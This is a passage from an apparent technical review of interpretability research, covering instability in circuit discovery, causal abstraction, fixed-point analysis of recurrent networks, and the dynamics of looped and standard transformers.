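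The three connections form a chain, so cutting any one of them breaks it. Yet when Chen and colleagues cut one in the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. The full model therefore can't be relying on the complete chain, and the connections must also matter in some other way.

Chen and colleagues take the result to mean that no single connection is indispensable. When they banned all three connections, they still found good subgraphs for sentences that introduce the repeated name first, and separate ones for sentences that introduce it second. But subgraphs meant to handle both kinds of sentence were right only 52% of the time. The combined task may therefore have a small common core.

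Searches also find different circuits partly because they require so little of a circuit. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared two targets for the same search method. The lowest overlap between repeated searches was 6% when the method aimed only for the right answer, and 34% when it tried to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. A subgraph found by optimising a mask shows what some of the model's weights can do by themselves, but finding out whether they do the same thing in the intact model requires further experiments on that model.

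Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many solutions. If each connection adds a fixed amount to the output scores, a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts. When there are far more sets of connections than distinguishable sums, some sets must have nearly the same effect. For example, there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 connections out of 40. If each adds between −1 and 1 to a score, and we ignore differences smaller than 0.001, there are only about 40,000 possible sums.

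However, a circuit has to match on every prompt. With two prompts, there are about 1.6 billion combinations of sums. With three, there are about 64 trillion, more than the number of sets, so the counting argument no longer guarantees a match. Even when it does guarantee one, the two sets might differ by only a few connections. For their main theorem, Chen and colleagues assume that two nearly separate sets with matching effects exist, and that the effects add up almost linearly. The theorem therefore explains how rival circuits could arise but is weak evidence that they are common.

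### Different data, different analysts

Most researchers don't look for other circuits that explain the same behaviour. They run a standard search on one dataset, and the circuit they find can depend on that dataset and on their settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured, prompt by prompt, the effect of changing each connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used fast gradient estimates instead of exact measurements, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

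They then made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, and repeated the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. Changing the search settings could alter the circuit even more. In a chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, one variant of the search found an indirect object circuit that overlapped by only 7% with the most typical one. But the indirect object circuits in this comparison had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they explained the model poorly, their instability is weak evidence that good circuits are unstable too.

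Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability, where repeated searches return different circuits, from non-identifiability, where several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. A search can be unstable because the dataset is too small, even if only one circuit is right. A search can also return the same circuit every time and miss others that are equally good.

Instability matters to anyone who has to rely on an explanation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems, and a provider might use a circuit to do so. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts would file compatible documents. The study combined seven kinds of choice, such as how to ablate a component and how to score a circuit, using only options from published work, to produce 15,840 analyses of indirect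 object identification in GPT-2 small. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers the behaviour depends on and how widely it is spread.

Slightly more than half of the analyses produced no circuit. Among the 7,561 that did, 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement, reached in 41% of these analyses, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, reached in 28%, attributed it to late layers. The score was the most influential of the seven choices, but even when both analyses in a pair used the same score, 59% of pairs led to different statements.

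Much of this disagreement arises because the circuits have different numbers of connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored how widely the behaviour was spread, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about which layers matter. But on this model and task, two analysts using the method would still get conflicting answers about a quarter of the time, which an auditor would be unlikely to accept.

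### Many diagrams, possibly one mechanism

Conflicting diagrams would matter less if they all described the same computation. The best evidence that they do comes from the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for copying rare and common tokens. In their largest model, the circuits from three searches on tokens of similar frequency shared only 21 to 27% of the connections. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on test data from another search as on test data from their own.

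The connections common to all the frequency bands included those of heads with a well-known role in copying. In the largest model, this shared core included all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the token the model has to copy. The searches seem to have found different routes for much the same information. If so, the stable explanation is that the model finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed, and the exact list of connections is partly an artifact of the search.

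Mahale objects that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable. Two of them agreed 60.3% of the time on whether they got a prompt right. A standard correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, shows how little this means:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often the circuits were right, we would expect about 59.7% agreement by chance, so kappa is only 0.015. But a third of these circuits had just ten connections, and the least accurate were right about half the time. We shouldn't expect two circuits that do no better than chance to agree more often than chance. The objection is stronger for the most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time but were wrong on largely different prompts.

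Some of the variation may reflect real differences inside the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to how the prompts were phrased, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. If the model handles different phrasings by different routes, each phrasing has its own correct circuit. Researchers could then identify each one and still be unable to predict the model's behaviour on a phrasing they hadn't tried. Weight-sparse models, which are trained to have few connections, also used different circuits for different phrasings, so this kind of training doesn't solve the problem.

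Wu and colleagues made more progress on the variation due to sampling. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 during the first half of a change in the input, and from 9 to 10 during the second half. The output rises by the same amount as the activation in the first half and doesn't respond to it in the second. Integrated gradients, the averaging method used in many circuit searches, multiplies the activation's total change of 10 by the average gradient of ½ and gives 5. Their method multiplies the activation's change in each half by the gradient in that half and adds the results, which gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9, the true change in the output. Circuits found from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much with this method as with integrated gradients, and often more.

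They also explain the extreme faithfulness scores that Miller and colleagues found on single prompts. These scores tend to arise when the full model's effect is close to zero. If that effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, faithfulness is 1,100%, even though the two differ by only 0.1.

Another approach is to report only the connections that remain when the settings change. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes an attribution graph with several combinations of thresholds and keeps the connections that appear every time. Some combinations prune nodes strictly and connections leniently, and others do the reverse. If each were stricter than the one before, the consensus would just be the strictest graph. The paper treats connections that appear in at least half of the graphs, but not all, as possible alternatives, and those that appear in fewer than half as noise.

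In two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the consensus was about 40 times smaller than all the graphs combined. Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as replacing the nodes of all the graphs did. Replacing the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. The consensus is robust to pruning thresholds, but every graph used the same learned features, so it doesn't show whether other features would lead to a different explanation.

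Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and guarantee that small changes to the dataset won't change the result. They run a circuit search many times, leaving out each example with probability p. If more than a fraction τ of the runs include a component, it goes into the circuit, and if more than τ exclude it, it stays out. Otherwise they make no decision. With high statistical confidence, no combination of up to r additions, removals or replacements of examples can reverse a decision, where

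r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, for instance, a decision stays the same under any four changes. In image networks and GPT-2 small, certified circuits were often smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. But Anani and colleagues' guarantee covers only one search method at a time, so two methods could produce certified circuits that have nothing in common.

### When any algorithm fits any network

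Researchers who start from an algorithm have the further problem of choosing how to translate its variables into activations. Their test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which says that an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes to the network's activations. Most researchers look for variables along straight directions in activation space, but the theory doesn't require this. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any algorithm to any network if the translation can be arbitrarily complex.

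XOR again shows how this can happen. Suppose a network computes it correctly, and one of its layers has a different state for each of the four inputs. One account is that this layer still holds a and b, and that later layers compute the answer. Another is that the layer already holds the answer, e, together with b. A researcher can support either account with a lookup table that assigns values to states. To change e from 1 to 0 while keeping b at 1, the researcher replaces the state for the input (0, 1) with the state for (1, 1). The network then outputs 0, as it should if the layer holds e. Every other swap also produces the output expected under both accounts, so both get perfect interchange scores, even though they differ on whether the layer has already computed the answer.

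Restricting the translation can settle which variables the layer holds. If the layer's state is the point (a, b) and variables must lie along straight directions, the layer holds a and b but not e. No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the answer is 1, from (0, 0) and (1, 1), where it is 0.

In a larger network, a flexible enough translation can recover the input from the state, run the proposed algorithm, and then produce a state that makes the remaining layers give the desired output. The researcher then credits the network with an algorithm that the translation ran. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on indirect object identification from language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

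Requiring straight directions removes much of this freedom, but it assumes that networks represent things that way. A model that represents the days of the week as points on a circle would not have a single direction for the day. If researchers allow curved translations to capture such cases, they need another way to limit the translation before it becomes powerful enough to fit anything, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled limit. Explanations by whole states have the same problem, since they also translate activations into meaningful variables. Random networks are a useful control for both kinds of explanation.

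### Does an explanation have to be unique?

On a pragmatic view, several different explanations of the same behaviour can all be acceptable, because an explanation only has to predict or control the network well enough for some purpose. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so engineers can use either without deciding which is true.

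On a realist view, an explanation should describe what the network actually does, so two incompatible accounts cannot both succeed. A realist can still accept many interchangeable lists of connections if they all belong to one mechanism at a coarser level. A realist can also point out that rival circuits, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, usually imply different results for some experiment, as the two readings of h₁ and h₂ did. Finding a rival is then a reason to run that experiment. But a decisive experiment may not always exist, and nobody can list all the rivals in a large model.

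How much this matters in practice depends on where the rival explanations disagree. On ordinary indirect object sentences, the rule "lower the score of the name that appears more often" describes GPT-2 small's answers fairly well. Wang and colleagues found that the full model usually still prefers the right name when each name appears twice, but the rule can't choose between them. An engineer who only deals with ordinary sentences could use the rule, but an auditor who relied on it would be wrong about how the model handles slightly longer texts.

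## Recurrent networks explained by fixed points and attractors

Researchers have taken explanation by whole states furthest in recurrent networks, which apply the same update at every step:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the input, and F is the update that the network learned in training. Because F is the same at every step, studying it once reveals something about every step. This doesn't work for an ordinary transformer, whose update changes at each layer.

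### How the method works

The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2013), which presents it for networks that change continuously in time. The version below is for networks that update in discrete steps.

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Hold the input constant, usually at zero. Starting from a recorded state, search for nearby states where the network hardly moves, by minimising the squared speed q(x) = |F(x) − x|². A state with q = 0 is a fixed point, and one where q is merely small is a slow point. Repeat from hundreds of recorded states.
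3. Around each of these points x*, replace F with a linear approximation. If δ is a small displacement from x*, then δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t), where J is the Jacobian of the update at x*.
4. Find the eigenvectors of J, the directions that the update only stretches or shrinks, and their eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so. A displacement dies out if its eigenvalue λ is smaller than 1 in size, grows if λ is larger than 1, and persists if λ is close to 1.
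5. Work out how the points and directions account for the network's behaviour on the task.

An eigenvalue λ also gives a memory span. A displacement shrinks to 37% of its size in 1/|ln |λ|| steps, which is about 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5 and about 1,000 steps for λ = 0.999.

Running the network until its state stops changing finds only attractors, but some of the most informative fixed points are saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along one or a few. For example, the two-neuron network that picks the larger of two numbers has a saddle at (0, 0), which attracts the state along the sum of the activations and repels it along their difference.

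### A memory that neither neuron holds

Consider a different network of two neurons, with these rules:

new a = 0.75a + 0.25b + input to A

new b = 0.25a + 0.75b + input to B

If the network starts at (0, 0) and A receives a single pulse of 1, the state becomes (1, 0). The next two states are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375), and the network eventually settles at (0.5, 0.5).

The eigenvalues are 1, for the direction in which both activations rise together, and 0.5, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Without further input, the sum a + b therefore stays constant while the difference between a and b halves at each step. Every state with a = b is a fixed point. These states form a line attractor, meaning that the network returns to the line when pushed off it and then stays at the point it reaches. A later pulse of 1 to B would move the state from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), so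 the position on the line records the total input so far.

The memory is the sum of the two neurons' activations, which stays at 1 after the pulse even as A's activation falls from 1 to 0.5. If a researcher fixes A at zero, B loses a quarter of its activation at every step and the memory disappears. The same happens to A if the researcher fixes B at zero. Ablating each neuron would show that both matter, but not that the network stores their sum.

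The memory also depends on exact weights. If the weight from each neuron to itself were 0.74 instead of 0.75, the larger eigenvalue would be 0.99, and (0, 0) would be the only fixed point. The network would still hold 90% of the sum after ten steps, which might be enough for its task. Trained networks rarely have weights this exact, and a search for only true fixed points could miss a memory like this one, so Sussillo and Barak also looked for slow points.

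Sussillo and Barak found both attractors and saddles in trained networks. One network of 1,000 neurons had to store three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by the latest pulse on its own input. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To check whether the network used the saddles to switch memories, they gradually increased the size of a pulse. As the pulse grew, the network's state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the attractor for the new memory.

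Another network, of 100 neurons, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two numbers. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet that contained only two true fixed points. The state drifted across the sheet, but too slowly to matter during a trial of about 30 seconds.

### Ignoring an input that still arrives

The best-known use of the method is a study of how a brain ignores information it doesn't need. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two macaques a cloud of coloured, moving dots for 750 milliseconds. A cue told the animals whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals from small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field,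 a part of prefrontal cortex. They made most of these recordings in separate sessions, so their trajectories show the average state for each type of trial rather than individual decisions.

Single neurons typically responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice. The researchers therefore reduced the population's activity to 12 dimensions and used regression to find one direction for each variable. As the monkeys gathered evidence, the state moved along the choice axis. Motion also pushed the state along the motion axis, even when the monkey was not supposed to be judging motion. Strong irrelevant motion pushed it further than medium-strength relevant motion, but only the relevant motion had much effect on the choice.

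This counts against the common idea that the brain filters out irrelevant motion before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The motion and choice axes also kept nearly the same directions in both contexts, so Mante and colleagues rejected two further models, in which context turns one of these axes towards the other. The colour data were less clear, and in one monkey they were compatible with early filtering.

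To find another explanation, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task, specifying only the right answers. Its trajectories resembled the monkeys', and its fixed points formed an approximate line attractor in each context, with an attractor at each end for one of the two choices. A brief pulse of either motion or colour at first moved the state along the line. As the state relaxed back to the line, it moved further in the same direction if the pulse was relevant in that context, and returned to where it had started if it was not.

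A small example shows how this is possible. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it. A motion pulse adds (1, 1) to the state and a colour pulse adds (1, −1), so both initially move it by 1 along the line. The network then applies one of two sets of rules:

motion context: new x = x + y/2, new y = y/2

colour context: new x = x − y/2, new y = y/2

| Context | After a motion pulse | After a colour pulse |
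|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5), (1.75, 0.25) … (2, 0) | (1, −1), (0.5, −0.5), (0.25, −0.25) … (0, 0) |
| Colour | (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25) … (0, 0) | (1, −1), (1.5, −0.5), (1.75, −0.25) … (2, 0) |

The final movement along the line is the dot product of the pulse with a vector s, which is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. At every fixed point of their trained network, the selection vector pointed along the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one.

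A list of tuned neurons would show that motion signals are present in both contexts, but not why they influence only one of the two decisions. The selection vector explains this. It is a property of the network's connections as a whole, so no single neuron's tuning would reveal it.

The explanation is better supported for the network than for the monkeys, because the researchers found the fixed points in the network and inferred that the brain works similarly. The network also didn't fully match the monkeys. Their motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, while the network's lasted as long as the input. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024) fits linear dynamics directly to prefrontal recordings from two monkeys doing this task.

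### Adding up the words of a review

Line attractors also appear in networks that process ordinary text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network to classify Yelp reviews, IMDB reviews and sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps) trained on the Yelp reviews.

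The activations of the network's individual units looked inscrutable, but two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variation in its states over 1,000 reviews. An untrained network's states varied along far more dimensions on the same text. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve aligned with the direction the network used to give its verdict. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it.

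The selection vector again gives the size of each word's lasting effect. If i is the immediate push from a word and λ is the eigenvalue along the curve, then

effect on the verdict k words later ≈ λᵏ × (s · i)

The slowest direction had a memory span of about 1,000 words, and the next two had spans of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the effect of the first word would be 84% of its original size along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two.

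A list of positive and negative units would show which words the network distinguishes. The line attractor also explains how the network combines those words over a whole review, why their order has little effect, and how quickly the network forgets them. Nearly all the networks used the same mechanism despite different designs and training data, although one network of the simplest type used a different one.

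To estimate how much of the network's performance this explains, we can compare the network with a much simpler model that ignores word order and just adds up positive and negative words. The simpler model scored 93.4% on Yelp and the LSTM scored 95.1%, so the LSTM's further abilities remove about a quarter of the simpler model's errors. On IMDB, the simpler model beat all four types of recurrent network.

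Some of the missing ability comes from handling phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with faster-fading directions associated with each modifier. Its state could briefly record a recent "not" while its position along the line stored the running total.

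The linear approximation was less faithful to the LSTM than the general picture was. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the approximation at the nearest fixed point to predict the LSTM's next state, the typical error was about 10%. These errors accumulated over whole reviews, and the approximation classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM did. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. Simple addition is therefore nearly enough for the task, but the equations extracted from the LSTM don't reproduce how it adds closely enough to replace it.

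The same approach extends to tasks with more than two answers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the attractors for N categories typically form a shape of N − 1 dimensions, so three categories give a triangle instead of a line.

### When the fixed points mislead

The search for fixed points usually starts from states that the network visits during normal use, so it can miss an attractor that the network reaches only on unusual inputs. This is a serious gap for an auditor. The search also requires a cut-off for how slowly a state must change to count as a fixed point, and researchers choose very different ones. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) required q to be below 0.0001, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues required it to be below 0.00000001. In the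 two-neuron memory with self-weights of 0.74, the state (0.5, 0.5) moves to (0.495, 0.495). Its q is 0.000025 under either paper's scaling, which is below the first cut-off but far above the second. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did find similar results with other cut-offs.

Another difficulty is that inputs change the fixed points. If neuron A in the original memory network receives a constant input of 0.1, the sum a + b grows by 0.1 at every step, so the network has no fixed points. A line attractor found with the input off describes how the network holds a memory between inputs, but it may be a poor guide to what the network does during an input. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) deals with this by holding the input constant within each period of a task and finding the fixed points for each period separately.

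Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, including Valerio Mante, reconsidered the 2013 network for this reason in *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* (2026). They looked for a slow manifold, a smooth curve or surface that attracts nearby states and along which those states then move more slowly. Unlike a linear approximation, a slow manifold can bend and contain several fixed points. For the 100-neuron network with its input on, they found a curve and fitted a single equation for movement along it. The equation reproduced the full network's trajectories with an average error of about 3%.

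With the input on, this curve has an attractor for each choice and an unstable point between them, which the input moves. For example, if the attractors are at −1 and 1 and the state starts at 0, positive evidence might move the unstable point to −0.3. The state is then on the positive side of that point and moves to 1. If negative evidence moves the point to 0.3 instead, the state moves to −1. On this account, the input determines the choice by changing which attractor the state will reach. In some cases, the state reached the correct attractor even though the input pushed it directly towards the wrong one.

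This is a real change from the 2013 account, in which relevant inputs push the state along a line. The difference may come partly from the conditions each group analysed. Mante and colleagues explained selection by how the network relaxed after brief pulses, with its input off. Marraffa and colleagues kept the input on, which is closer to watching the dots. A good explanation of the network should cover both conditions, and Marraffa and colleagues' moving fixed points come closer to that than a single line does.

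They also reanalysed a network that stores an angle. Earlier researchers had found a ring of slow points, each storing one angle, and called it a ring attractor. The reanalysis found that the ring contained one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two slow paths. Given enough time, almost every stored angle would drift to the same value. As with the two-neuron memory, a continuous set of true fixed points requires exact weights, but a slow ring survives small changes to them.

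A correct map of the fixed points can still fit several mechanisms. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024) shows that a line attractor is compatible with a range of ways to make a context-dependent choice. Since the movement along the line is s · i, context can change the selection vector s, the input i, or both. In the small example with motion and colour, suppose the network always uses the rules of the motion context, but the sign of y in its inputs is reversed whenever colour is relevant. The line attractor and the final answers are the same as before, but the selection now happens in the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) also reports that the classical analysis can't distinguish the leading candidate mechanisms on a version of the task designed for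 rats.

Networks with different layouts of fixed points can also select inputs in the same way. When Mante and colleagues changed how they trained their network, one variant had a single attractor with a trail of slow points instead of a line attractor, and another had a saddle between two attractors. Both still selected inputs as the original did. The layout of fixed points is therefore a useful clue to the mechanism, but identifiability is as much a problem here as it is for circuits.

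Interventions can help test whether a state is an attractor, because a network should return to an attractor after being disturbed. The mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe tested this. Activity in the motor area recovered only if the other hemisphere was still working, so the explanation also has to include the connection between the hemispheres. Someone who recorded only one hemisphere might have seen an attractor and wrongly concluded that its whole mechanism was there.

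### Language models that repeat their layers

Most language models are not recurrent in this sense, but some newer ones pass their state through the same block of layers many times before producing the next token. In these looped models, one pass through the block is the update F, so researchers can again look for fixed points. A practical reason to do so is that when a model reasons by repeating its layers, the steps don't appear as readable text.

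In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models, with 770 million to 3.5 billion parameters, on 256 school mathematics problems. After each pass, they measured how far the residual stream was from its value after 128 passes. The residual stream settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops, but it kept drifting in Ouro.

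After a model settles, its layers still change the state, but they make the same changes on every pass. Suppose a block has two layers, one that halves a number and one that adds 1. If the number starts at 2, the first layer changes it to 1 and the second changes it back to 2, and every later pass does the same. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the state moves between them in a cycle. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in the three models that settled. Each layer's attention patterns also became constant, as they must when the same weights act on nearly the same vectors.

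Whether a model settles depends partly on input injection, which means feeding the original text's representation back in at every pass. If e is that representation, one can write the update as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + a nonlinear remainder

Without the remainder, the state settles if every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size. In the looped Llama, the largest was 0.48, so this linear part alone would shrink any difference between two starting states to less than 0.3% of its original size after eight passes. The memory network needed an eigenvalue of 1 because its input came only once. A looped model with input injection receives the text again at every pass, so it can safely lose its starting state. However, this linear argument doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the residual stream, and it leaves out the remainder, which is most of what the layers compute.

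The best evidence that these dynamics matter comes from an experiment by Blayney and colleagues, who replaced A with a single adjustable number. They trained small models with values from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 passes, and then ran them for up to 128. With a value of 1, the residual stream kept growing, the layers' attention behaviour drifted and predictions worsened beyond 16 passes. With 0.25, all three remained stable. The experiment varied a property of the whole state that researchers could not have changed by ablating one neuron. But each value required a newly trained model, so the results show how stability affects models of this type, not how any one of them reaches an answer.

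Earlier work on Huginn found that some tokens do not settle, and their states instead circle indefinitely or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues looked for these states on a full set of test problems and found them in only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens, or 0.14% when the problems followed a long description of the assistant's character. The exact figures depend on thresholds they set by eye. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) adds that tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of passes. Later tokens can settle before earlier ones, and a token's position is a poor predictor of when it will settle.

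State-space models, another family of language models, also carry a state from token to token by a repeated update. Within each layer, this update is linear in the state, so researchers can compute its eigenvalues without approximating it. But in versions such as Mamba, the current token changes the update's coefficients, so how long the state retains information may vary from one passage to the next.

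The dynamical description of looped models is still much less complete than that of the sentiment networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could say what a position on the line meant and how a word changed it. Nobody has given a comparable meaning to the fixed points of Huginn, which differ from one text to another. Blayney and colleagues found that a simple classifier could extract the answers to multiple-choice questions from Huginn's state with increasing accuracy over roughly the first ten passes, after which the improvement levelled off. The state therefore becomes more useful as it settles, but this doesn't explain how the model computes the answer.

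The circling states are just as hard to interpret. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an orbit might be part of the computation, or might be a slowly fading disturbance that continues after the computation is done. The review also cites evidence that looped transformers with the same design, training objective and performance can end up with different dynamics. A researcher could test an orbit by damping it inside the model. The answers should get worse if the orbit is part of the computation, but stay the same and arrive sooner if it is only a disturbance.

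## Transformers described by the path of their state

An ordinary transformer passes its state through each layer only once, unlike a looped model. We can still treat its layers as steps in time, because each one adds something to the state it receives:

h(l+1) = h(l) + fₗ(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream before layer l, and fₗ(h(l)) is what that layer adds. Euler's method, a standard way to compute the path of a moving point, has the same form, with time in place of depth. Given a rule for the point's velocity at every position, it moves the point a short way at its current velocity, finds the velocity at the new position, and repeats.

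The analogy is imperfect. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, so the vector at one position does not determine its own next value, and a complete state has to include the vectors at every position. The rule fₗ also changes from layer to layer, whereas a fixed point requires a rule that stays the same. The process stops after a few dozen steps, which may be too few for nearby states to return to an attractor.

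*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) therefore defines a basin as all the states at a given layer from which the remaining layers produce the same output. Suppose the state is a single number h and two layers remain. The first adds 1, the second doubles the result, and the output is "yes" if the final number is positive. The "yes" basin is every h above −1 before the first layer and every h above 0 before the second. States in the same basin need not approach one another, so a basin in this sense doesn't imply an attractor. In this example, the states 1 and 2 before the first layer are both in the "yes" basin but end up farther apart, at 4 and 6.

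One can also follow the state from one generated token to the next. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls this path horizontal and the path through the layers vertical. A horizontal path is more like the path of a recurrent network because the same network produces every step, but each step also depends on which token the model sampled.

### Why idealised attention pulls tokens together

The most rigorous results about vertical paths concern a simplified transformer. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token as a point xᵢ on a sphere. Each point moves towards a weighted average of all the points:

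velocity of xᵢ = the part of Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ at right angles to xᵢ

wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

The weights wᵢⱼ are the attention pattern, and β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. Using only the part at right angles to xᵢ keeps the point on the sphere, which represents the rescaling in a real model.

With two tokens and β = 0, the angle φ between them shrinks at a rate of sin φ. If they start 90° apart, they are about 40° apart after one unit of time, 15° after two and 6° after three. With β = 9, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and two tokens at 90° approach each other about 4,000 times more slowly than at β = 0.

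For any number of tokens in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. The proof uses an energy, the average of exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs, which is largest when the tokens coincide. The tokens' motion always raises this energy, and they eventually come to rest. Every other resting arrangement is a saddle, from which some small shift raises the energy, and only a negligible set of starting arrangements leads to a saddle. Earlier work on synchronisation had already established this convergence to a single point. Geshkovski and colleagues added that the tokens converge exponentially fast if they start at random and there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

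If a real language model reached this end state, it would make the same prediction at every position. To explain why real models don't do this, Geshkovski and colleagues point to simulations in which tokens quickly form a few clusters that then take a very long time to merge. A model with a limited number of layers could stop before the clusters merge. Rigollet, one of the original four mathematicians, reviews later work on these long-lived clusters in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025).

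The theorem applies to a much simplified transformer, with one attention head, no MLP layers, unlimited time and the same trivial weights throughout, in which tokens can attend to later ones. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, allowed other weights and found that the final arrangement depends on the matrix that determines what attention copies. The group also tested a trained language model, ALBERT, on a paragraph from Wikipedia. Its token vectors grew steadily more alike, and more so when the researchers ran it for extra layers. But ALBERT's layers all share the same weights, which makes it an unusually favourable case. The theorem shows that attention's averaging pulls tokens together, an effect that the rest of a trained model may strengthen or oppose. It doesn't explain how any particular model produces an answer.

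### Rotations in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, applied tools from neuroscience to a trained model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each of 1,000 passages, before every attention layer and every MLP layer, which gave 64 steps of 4,096 numbers per passage. They call each coordinate of the stream a unit, although it is not a neuron.

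Across passages, the correlation between a unit's value at one step and its value at the next started above 0.8 and rose with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts found this unexpected, because the stream's coordinates are no more special than any other set of axes. But each layer adds its output to the whole previous vector, so we should expect continuity along any axis. If the state started at zero and every step added independent noise of the same size, the correlation between steps k and k + 1 would be √(k/(k + 1)), which is 0.71 for k = 1, 0.95 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 50. We can therefore learn little about what Llama computes from high and rising correlations. The correlations also fit earlier findings, cited in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026), that a linear map predicts each layer's state almost perfectly from the one before.

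Fernando and Guitchounts then plotted each unit's value against its gradient, which is how much the value changes from step to step. The paths averaged 10.74 full rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They liken these paths to unstable periodic orbits, loops that a system would keep following if nothing disturbed it.

Much of this rotation comes from the plot itself. Above the horizontal axis the gradient is positive, so the value is rising and the point moves right, while below the axis it moves left. The point for any value that rises and falls will therefore tend to circle clockwise, whatever causes the rise and fall.

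The effect is large enough that a unit with no structure, whose value follows a random walk, would rotate about as much as Llama's units did. In this random walk, each change in the unit's value is an independent draw from the same bell curve, and the gradient is half the difference between the values on either side. On suitably scaled axes, the path's turns centre on 90° clockwise. About 7% exceed 180° and so count as smaller anticlockwise turns, which lowers the average to 64°. A path of 64 points has 62 turns, which add up to about 11 rotations (62 × 64°).

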